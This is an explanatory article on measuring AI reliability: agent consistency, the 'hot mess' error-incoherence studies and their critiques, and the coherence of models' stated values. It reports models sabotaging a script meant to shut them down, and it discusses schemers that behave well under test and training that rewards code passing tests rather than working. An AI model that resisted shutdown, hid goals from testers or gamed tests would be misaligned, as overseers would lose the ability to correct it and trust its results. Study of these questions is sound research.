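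Visual perception accounted for 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. Because 79 of the exam's 136 families use images, a model's score depends heavily on its visual perception and may underrate the model for someone who only works with text.

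Rojas also warns that a model with a single-try score of 96% to 98% could fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. If errors were independent, the model would fail most tasks of 17 steps at 96%, or of 35 steps at 98%. But the exam's results show that errors are far from independent. The model might almost always succeed at a long task of steps it handles well, but fail much sooner at one that requires counting objects in photographs.

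Kelly and colleagues looked for seed questions that models get wrong, so Astra's error rate on ordinary simple questions is probably lower than the 2.2% they measured. They may also have included some seeds because of a chance error. If all five models had a 99% chance of answering a question correctly, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one error in 20 attempts.

The selection could also favor some companies. Two of the five models used to choose the seeds came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam may contain more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude than ones that are hard for GPT. OpenAI's models have the top two single-try scores, but nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the selection helped them.

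Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters also had to answer each seed correctly for it to enter the final set, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The models' comparable single-try scores are 96% to 98%, so the best models make fewer mistakes on these questions than people do. Their mistakes are surprising because the same models can do much more complex tasks.

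### Agents that repeat the same task

An agent has more chances to vary than a chatbot answering one question, because it can take many steps and choose among many tools. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

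Each agent did every task five times. The temperature was zero except for reasoning models, which don't let users set it. For a task with success rate p, the researchers define outcome consistency as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

and average it over the tasks. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails. It is 0.36 for four successes in five runs and 0.04 for three. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the problem with an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical requests and denies it in the other two.

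The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Dividing by that maximum of 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². With five runs, the estimate is slightly too high on average. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a true consistency of 0, but its measured score will average 0.2, because five runs often give a lopsided mix of successes and failures by chance.

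Consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest. From run to run, the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and how much computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Overall reliability, an average that also covers robustness and confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues warn that these results may make agents look better than they are in ordinary use, where they often run at temperatures above zero.

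Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to solve a problem. The formula may also contribute, because it scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. An agent with a 5% chance of success on every task has a consistency of 0.81, while a better one with a 60% chance scores 0.04.

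To test how well agents handle rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, capping the score at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9. Scores differed widely between models, although the newest models were generally a little better. Most models coped well when the researchers made a fifth of their tool calls fail, so it is odd that rewording a task could still make an agent fail. The ratio may understate the problem because it compares only totals. An agent that fails ten tasks it passed in the original wording, and passes ten it failed, still scores 1.

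Each agent also rated its confidence after finishing a task. Claude models were especially well calibrated on both benchmarks, which adds to the evidence from the document and labeling tests in the previous section. Confidence discrimination generally improved only on τ-bench, and on GAIA it got worse in some of the most recent models. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton team's summary of the study, concludes that reliability scores from a single benchmark can be misleading, since an agent that is reliable on one kind of task may struggle on another.

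### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that nobody needs to measure reliability separately, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that is always right is always consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states 100% confidence. On this view, developers who keep raising accuracy will make their models reliable without working on reliability separately.

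The researchers agree that the argument holds for a perfect model, but say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue, because people keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Meanwhile, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as models A and B in the first section.

By the consistency formula, an agent with average accuracy a has an average consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is the value when every task is equally hard. At 60% accuracy that minimum is only 0.04, so one can infer almost nothing about consistency from accuracy. At 90% it is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. The objection therefore becomes stronger as models approach 100% accuracy on a particular kind of task. But even at 99%, an agent with the same chance of success on every task will make at least one mistake in 63% of batches of 100 tasks. Whether that is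 acceptable depends on how much damage a mistake does and whether anyone will catch it.

A different objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses a model to brainstorm wants new ideas on each run. Rabanser and colleagues agree and suggest that users leave out or reweight any measure that conflicts with their purpose.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested consistency in conditions closer to everyday use. Its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five marking criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over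 time and when asked in a different way.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other errors were more consistent, with several chatbots presenting rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some giving outdated policies or figures as current.

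A daily test can't show why an answer changed. The random draws will differ between Sunday and Monday, but the company may also have updated the model or its software, and a chatbot that searches the web may have found different pages. Some answers should also change, because a policy can change during the ten weeks. To separate these causes, a tester would have to ask each question many times on the same day as well as on different days. If the answers vary as much within a day as between days, random draws are enough to explain the variation.

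The cause of the inconsistency makes little difference to someone who asks a chatbot once whether they need ID to vote. They see one answer and can't tell from it that the chatbot might have said something else the day before.

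## Separating random errors from systematic ones

By repeating a question, a tester can find out whether a wrong answer is the one a model usually gives or an occasional slip. Statisticians separate the two kinds of error with the bias-variance decomposition. Suppose a man who weighs 70 kilos steps on a bathroom scale twice, and it shows 71 and then 75. The average reading is 73, so the scale has a bias of 3 kilos, and each reading is 2 kilos away from that average. The squared errors are 1 and 25. Their average is 13, which splits exactly into two parts:

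average squared error = bias² + variance

13 = 3² + 2²

Adjusting the scale would remove the bias. Averaging many readings would remove the variance, but the result would still be 3 kilos too high.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this decomposition to language models. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by acting erratically in ways that serve no goal at all. Their measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs:

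error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The score is the share of a model's error that is random. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are all random. A model that is rarely wrong can therefore have the same score as one that is usually wrong.

### The essay and survey behind the idea

The idea comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper and was then at Google. He was responding to a common argument about AI risk, in which a superintelligent machine pursues a slightly mistaken goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, so effectively that it destroys humanity. The argument assumes that smarter machines will also be more coherent, meaning that all their actions will serve the same goal. He observed that people are the smartest animals, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. His "hot mess theory"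 holds that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. In a footnote, he restated it as a prediction that variance will contribute more than bias to a superintelligent machine's misbehavior.

He tested the theory by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked every entry by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

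The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested another explanation, that people may rate a clever creature as incoherent because they can't follow its plans.

Readers raised further problems in the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. One was that the coherence ratings may measure simplicity instead. An oak tree seems coherent because a simple description covers nearly everything it does, even though it isn't pursuing a goal in any sense that matters for AI risk. Another was that the choice of institutions may have biased the results. If an institution becomes famous by being either clever or well organized, a list of famous ones will leave out those that are neither. Cleverness and organization could then appear negatively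 correlated on the list even if they are unrelated in the world.

A more basic objection was that a powerful agent doesn't need to be coherent to do harm. A person may be far less coherent than an amoeba, but still kills millions of amoebas when cleaning a floor. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this objection, writing that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore recommends asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings, and judges that the essay's arguments only weakly support its conclusions.

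### The squared-error form

The 2026 paper used measurements instead of people's opinions. For a multiple-choice question, the tester can write each answer as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the option the model chose and a 0 for each of the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences between this list and the list for the correct answer. A wrong answer has an error of 2, because the two lists differ by 1 in two places.

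Suppose a model is wrong with probability e and always chooses the same wrong option. Its average answer then has 1 − e on the right option and e on the wrong one, which gives

error = 2e

bias² = e² + e² = 2e²

variance = 2e − 2e² = 2e(1 − e)

error-incoherence = 2e(1 − e) / 2e = 1 − e

So the model appears more incoherent as it errs less often on such a question. If its error rate falls from 40% to 10%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Its answers become much steadier, with variance falling from 0.48 to 0.18, but squared bias falls by a much larger proportion, from 0.32 to 0.02, so variance makes up more of the remaining error. A model that guesses blindly among four options has an error-incoherence of 0.5, lower than either of these values.

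To score a model on a whole test, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over all the questions and divide by the total error. Models A and B from the first section are both right 80% of the time, but A always gets the same 20 questions wrong, so it has no variance and scores 0. B has a 20% chance of error on every question, so it scores 0.8 if it always gives the same wrong answer to a given question.

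### The KL form

The paper's main measure doesn't use squared error. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The error on a run is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right option. Averaged over runs, it splits as follows:

error = KL(right answer ‖ average) + mean of KL(average ‖ each run)

The two terms are the bias and the variance. The "average" is a geometric mean. The tester averages the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiates the results, and rescales them to add up to 1.

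If a model answers with a single letter, it gives the other options a probability of zero, which has no finite logarithm. The researchers therefore add 10⁻¹² to every probability, so each wrong answer adds about 27.6 to the total error.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out what this does to single-letter answers. If g is the share of runs that give the right answer and m is the share that give the most common answer, then

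bias ≈ 27.6 × (m − g)

variance ≈ 27.6 × (1 − m)

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − g)

When the right answer is also the most common one, m equals g and error-incoherence is about 1, whether the model errs on 1% of runs or 40%. Graham and colleagues made up four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the paper's code. The last column of the table shows the results of the squared-error formula for the same answers.

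| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence (KL) | Error-incoherence (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 |

The KL score ranks the model in the first row as the most incoherent of the four, which doesn't match the ordinary meaning of the word. But the score makes sense if the aim is to find errors that repetition can fix. Whenever the right answer is the most common one, a majority vote over enough runs will find it, so it is useful to count all of the model's errors on that question as random.

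Problems arise when testers compare models with different accuracy. Suppose a weak model is tested repeatedly on 100 questions. It always gives the same wrong answer to each of 40 questions, always gets another 40 right, and is right on 80% of runs for the remaining 20. A stronger model always gets 10 wrong, always gets 70 right, and is right on 90% of runs for the same 20.

| | Weak model | Stronger model |
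|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong answers per run of the test | 44 | 12 |
| Of these, departures from the model's usual answer | 4 | 2 |
| Error-incoherence (KL) | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The stronger model departs from its usual answer half as often but scores almost twice as high, because it has eliminated most of its consistent errors. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the paper's main finding about model size.

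The effect is a serious problem for the comparisons between small and large models, which relied on single-letter answers from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. It applies less directly to the leading commercial models, which wrote a probability for every option, although Hägele and colleagues report that single-letter answers gave similar results. The effect is a poor explanation for the paper's findings about long reasoning, because models made more errors on the questions they reasoned about longest, and a higher error rate on any one question tends to lower the score.

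### Longer reasoning and more random errors

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. They ran each question or task at least 30 times because their estimates of bias and variance stabilized at about 30 runs.

| Test | Content | What counted as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Probability on wrong options |
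| MMLU | 5,700 academic questions, 100 per subject | Wrong answers |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software-repair tasks | Share of automatic checks that the repaired code failed |
| Model-written evaluations | Questions about matters such as self-preservation | Answers other than the one labeled safe |

The 30 runs on GPQA and MMLU used ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt, with three runs per set, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random draws. The method also assumes that the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong, a model that consistently gives the right answer will appear to have a bias.

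The researchers grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, and software tasks by how many actions the models took. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model they tested. Bias and variance both increased, but variance increased faster.

The alignment results are noisier. For the multiple-choice versions, the researchers showed only the sets of questions that had a noticeable trend, so the pattern may be less general than it looks. They also had models answer in their own words, without options, and used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These answers mostly varied more when the models reasoned longer, but the researchers could not measure bias in them because there was no fixed target. In one of the most variable multiple-choice examples, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options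 on almost every run.

Difficulty is an alternative explanation, since models reason longer about hard questions. To control for it, the researchers split the runs on each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. On GPQA, accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs. Splitting SWE-bench runs the same way, by number of actions, gave a similar result.

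This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but two other explanations remain. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support any of them. This feature of the question would make longer runs end in more varied answers for any model. A model may also reason longer on a particular run because it has already become confused.

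The best evidence on whether long reasoning causes random errors comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled the length by changing the reasoning budget, a setting developers provide for how much a model reasons. Raising the budget improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors more random, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. The researchers suspect that larger budgets give models more chance to notice and correct mistakes, but the companies don't publish how the budgets work. The researchers also counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, as a rough sign of self-correction. The count had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA and a positive one on MMLU.

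Unusually long reasoning is therefore a useful warning that a model might answer differently on another run. But the experiments don't justify making a model reason less.

### Larger models

The results for model size are much less consistent. Hägele and colleagues divided the MMLU questions into five groups by how long Qwen3 32B, their largest Qwen3 model, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on the easier groups. On the hardest group they tended to have higher error-incoherence, because bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. The results on GPQA were similar. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

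The trend on the hardest questions is noisy. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique that appeared soon after the paper, dismisses the rises in the Qwen3 results as noise. It also points out that error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group. In Meta's Llama 3 models, it didn't rise even on the hardest group.

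Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the raw answers from all three families with four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers, or how widely they spread over the options
- how often two runs of the same question disagree
- how often a run differs from the model's most common answer
- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest, but the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models still had higher error-incoherence than the smallest ones. On GPQA, the four measures were also lower for the largest model in each family.

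These findings are compatible. The larger models changed their answers less often, but their consistent errors fell proportionally more, so random errors made up a larger share of those that remained. For choosing a model to answer hard questions, the fall in both kinds of error matters more than the rise in the random share. The share matters for narrower decisions, such as whether to spend money on repeated runs or on better training.

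The researchers also trained their own small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function resembled a four-dimensional valley, much steeper in some directions than others. They ran an ordinary optimizer on it from 20,000 random starting points and trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each step. They then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own from 4,096 different starting points.

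Larger models ended closer to the bottom of the valley. Their average end point improved faster than the spread around it did, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of steps, though it leveled off sooner in small models that lost the path and got stuck. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

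This is a clean experiment, but it measures a different kind of variance from the question-answering tests. The models always chose their most probable token, so the spread came from different starting points, not from repeated runs. According to the critique, it's also the case that a small model that misses the bottom of the valley in a consistent direction can't do the task well and isn't pursuing a goal of its own.

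### Averaging over runs

Testers can reduce random errors by averaging. Averaging the probabilities from E independent runs cuts the variance to 1/E of its original value and leaves the bias the same. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by running o4-mini 320 times on each GPQA question and comparing averages of up to 32 runs.

The effect on model B is easy to calculate. On each question it has a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.32.

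| Runs averaged | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Going from one run to four cuts the total error by 0.24, while the next twelve runs cut it by only 0.06. The error can't fall below 0.08, because B's average answer puts about 20% on the wrong option however many runs are averaged.

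Taking B's most common answer instead, as in the majority vote in the first section, would remove nearly all of the remaining error after enough runs. Neither method reduces model A's error, which is all bias.

Agents can seldom average over repeated attempts. A chatbot can answer a science question 16 times before anyone acts on the result, but an agent that has deleted a customer's booking can't undo that and try again. Random errors may also accumulate over a long task, since each wrong action changes the situation the agent faces next. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to reduce error-incoherence too, though averaging is the only kind they tested directly. An agent could, for example, write several plans and compare them before taking any action it can't undo.

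### What the word "incoherence" suggests

The paper originally called its measure "incoherence", and the critique mainly objects that this name makes it easy for readers to confuse a statistical ratio with the ordinary meaning of the word. Under this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, while a highly capable model with almost no bias and a little variance counts as extremely incoherent, even if it is more consistent than any human.

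One of the researchers agreed that the term was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. People also use "coherence" to mean making few errors, or making errors that fit together within a single conversation, and the paper studied neither. The revised paper and blog post use "error-incoherence", although the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still has the old term. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper, and accepted that the broken model would count as coherent. The revised post also clarifies that the measure doesn't describe how consistent a model is when it succeeds.

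Graham and colleagues point out that even a perfectly coherent agent can give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or if the agent has no preference between the options. In one case they describe, models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Most of the resistance disappeared when the prompt stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

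They therefore wrote 175 short questions with clear or high-stakes answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model then sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested took the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question, on a scale where two equally common positions count as 2. This suggests that ambiguity and indifference explain some of the variation in other tests. It doesn't show that the models are coherent in general, since the researchers chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse.

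### Does the safety conclusion follow?

The first version of the blog post presented the results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Its example was an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. The revised version keeps the example but presents the results only as "a piece of evidence". It reports an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and how incoherent errors are, although one caption still describes the errors of larger and more intelligent systems as often more incoherent.

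Sohl-Dickstein still defends a fairly strong reading. In his view, larger models' errors on a fixed task are not reliably less random, and errors become more random as tasks get longer. Since people will give smarter models longer tasks, he expects their errors to become more incoherent overall. He notes that two of the paper's three comparisons between intelligence and error incoherence show a clear positive relationship.

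However, those two comparisons are the 2023 survey, which recorded 11 people's opinions about a concept on which they disagreed, and the synthetic optimizer, whose largest model had only 5 million parameters. The third comparison, between real language models answering questions, had mixed results. His forecast also assumes that the relationship between reasoning length and errors in mid-2025 models will hold for future models doing much longer tasks, which those models may do partly by correcting their own mistakes.

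The critique and its replies disagree most about how much these results reveal about far more capable systems. The critique gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and questions why its high incoherence should be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would be much better than having the two values reversed, because any unintended goal the model pursued would change from run to run and over time. He also argues that trends measured in small systems have often held in much larger ones, and he trusts them more than thought experiments. This is a fair defense of measuring error types, but he would need to extrapolate the trend with model size, which is the least stable result in the paper.

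Bias on these tests also doesn't establish that a model has a goal of its own. A model that consistently picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has usually learned something false, but a model that deliberately gave that answer every time would also score 0. Most of the tests gave models no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, so a fall in bias mostly shows that the models had learned more. The alignment questions come closer to testing for goals, but they rely on models' descriptions of their own dispositions rather than on observations of their behavior.

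According to the critique, the paper "basically assumes away" deceptive schemers, models that hide an unintended goal. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want, which is bias by definition. That is true once the schemer acts on its goal, but a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test adds nothing to the measured bias, and its few remaining errors could all be unintentional. Sohl-Dickstein wrote in the 2023 essay that a subtly misaligned, highly coherent AI may seem cooperative until its goal conflicts with human interests. Such a model could have an error-incoherence near 1 until then.

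Developers can also train a model toward the wrong goal by accident, for example by rewarding code that passes tests when they want code that works. Hägele and colleagues say their tasks probably involved little of this. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect systematic error to outweigh random error as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue the reward more reliably. They therefore recommend more research on badly chosen training goals. This advice is sounder than the forecast of industrial accidents, because it doesn't depend on larger models making more random errors.

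The experiments show that when these models failed after unusually long reasoning, another run would often have produced a different answer. They can't show whether a model also has a stable unintended goal, because measuring bias this way requires a known target. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals and hidden objectives.

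## Whether answers about values and preferences fit together

Many questions about values, such as whether to cure malaria or blindness, have no right answer against which a tester could measure a model's bias. But the tester can still compare the model's answers with one another. If the model changes its choice when the tester swaps the order of the two cures, its answers don't express a single fixed preference.

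### Checks that need no answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave an early general statement of this method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted to test systems whose answers people can't check, either because the system outperforms every human or because nobody knows the truth yet. The tester picks questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one of them must be wrong. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

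The method found faults even in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. If a chess position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who should win. But doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions.

A failed consistency check proves that an answer is wrong only if a true answer exists. For preferences, it shows only that no single fixed set of preferences produced all the answers. Passing the checks doesn't show that a model's values are good, since a model could consistently prefer cruelty.

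As with factual questions, researchers can check consistency by repeating the question, rewording it, and reversing the order of the options. They can also check for contradictions between answers to different questions. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. A model that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea has a preference cycle, and no ranking of the three drinks can account for its answers. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

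### The case for coherent values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have coherent values. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and generally ran each prompt ten times.

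They then fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the model values it. Because a model's choices vary, each outcome's utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The function predicts that the model will choose outcome x over outcome y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average is 1 point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

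The function predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. GPT-4o's ranking of the outcomes stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, changed the labels on the options, or added typos. Some of the values were disturbing. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

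Smaller models often picked the same letter, A or B, regardless of which outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. They average over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, disagree with this treatment. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 on a set of everyday questions. Excluding the models that strongly favored one position weakened the correlation to −0.60 on those questions, and to −0.25 on a set of professional tasks, which could easily be due to chance. They prefer to include those models because they consider a contradiction incoherent whatever its cause.

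Both treatments are reasonable, for different questions. Position bias harms anyone who relies on a model's choices, whatever its cause, so it should count against the model. But picking option A whenever it has no preference doesn't mean a model has contradictory values.

The ban on ties may also make weak preferences look important. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favored some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint every time. The forced choices weren't random, since they favored particular countries. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that it expresses only when it must choose, or it may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer. Khan and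 colleagues didn't repeat the calculation behind the ten-to-one figure, but their result is a good reason not to assume GPT-4o would make that trade if it could decline.

### Fitting old choices and predicting new ones

A utility function that fits a model's past choices is weak evidence that the model has values. Suppose a tester lines up 500 outcomes and asks the model which it prefers in each of the 499 neighboring pairs. Even if the model picks at random, some utility function will fit its answers perfectly, because comparisons between neighbors in a line can't form a cycle. That function would predict only about half of the model's next 499 random answers.

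It is therefore better to fit the function to some of the choices and test it on the rest, as Mazeika and colleagues did. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the held-back choices, which would not be possible if the models had chosen at random. However, the outcomes in the held-back questions had also appeared, in other pairs, among the choices used to fit the function, so the test doesn't show what the models would do with new outcomes or outside a questionnaire.

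Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the preferences affected the models' work. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Language models acting as judges then compared pieces written for outcomes the writing model ranked high with pieces written for outcomes it ranked low. They preferred the pieces for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

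A direct appeal to work hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models were able to do better work. Their work also got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the promised outcomes. The rankings therefore predicted choices between outcomes very well but didn't predict effort. Mazeika and colleagues found that rankings predicted behavior better in a task closer to the original one. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

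### One hundred ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend to new outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Each resulting seven-step "ladder" varies one property, such as the quality of a product or the depth of a recession.

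People reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps and whether they differed in anything besides the intended property. One hundred of 146 ladders remained. The check for other differences was lenient. It clearly passed only nine ladders and kept 115 with inconclusive results, so some steps may still differ in other ways.

The researchers compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements on other subjects. They ran each pair 20 times at temperature zero, ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step. The win rate is the share of runs in which the model chose the ladder's statement. Each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next, so the whole curve fails if the model chooses step 4 in 50% of runs and step 5 in 48%.

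Choices generally followed the ladders. The best-fitting curve that never changes direction explained 93% of the variation in win rates, on average across the curves (an isotonic R² of 0.93). Curves that fall all the way can also score well on this measure, but a separate test found a statistically significant upward trend in 77% of curves. A formula fitted to 80% of the pairs predicted choices on the rest much better with the real order of the steps than with a shuffled order.

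Yet across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of curves never reversed. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from the base version of GLM-4.5, which had no training as an assistant, and the highest, 80.1%, came from Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The models ranked the steps themselves reliably, choosing the higher of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time. The reversals appeared only when the models compared the steps with something else.

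Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. The two sets of results differ less than they seem to, because a seven-step curve has six chances to reverse and a single reversal fails the test. If reversals were independent and equally likely at each of those six points, a pass rate of 59.5% would imply only about an 8% chance of reversal at each one. A model can therefore have a ranking that predicts most of its choices and still fail this test often.

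### Noise, flat curves and the effect of reasoning

Chance would produce some reversals even in a model with perfectly orderly preferences. Suppose its true win rate rises by 10 points at each step, from 20% to 80%. With 20 independent runs per step, only about 19% of curves would pass. The rest would have at least one step that scored lower than the step before it.

Sampling noise probably explains fewer of the actual reversals, because most repeated runs at temperature zero give the same answer, and Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were usually near 0 or 1. They describe a check to estimate how many reversals are consistent with sampling noise, but don't report its results.

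A more likely cause is wording. Each step is worded only one way, and a tester would need several wordings to find out whether rephrasing would have changed the choice. A model that reverses its choice because of a phrase is still hard to rely on, but the weight it gives the property may be quite steady.

The pass rate can also be too high, because a flat curve always passes. If a model prefers every version of a statement about personal savings to a global disaster, its seven win rates are all 100%. That is coherent, but it doesn't show whether the model prefers some steps to others. A model that always answers A would also pass every time, because it would choose the ladder's statement in exactly ten of the 20 runs at every step. A model that chose at random on every run would also have a true win rate of 50% at every step, but it would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

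Flat curves matter for the study's main finding about reasoning, as the six models tested both with and without it show.

| | Never reversed: reasoning off | Never reversed: reasoning on | Clear upward trend: reasoning off | Clear upward trend: reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
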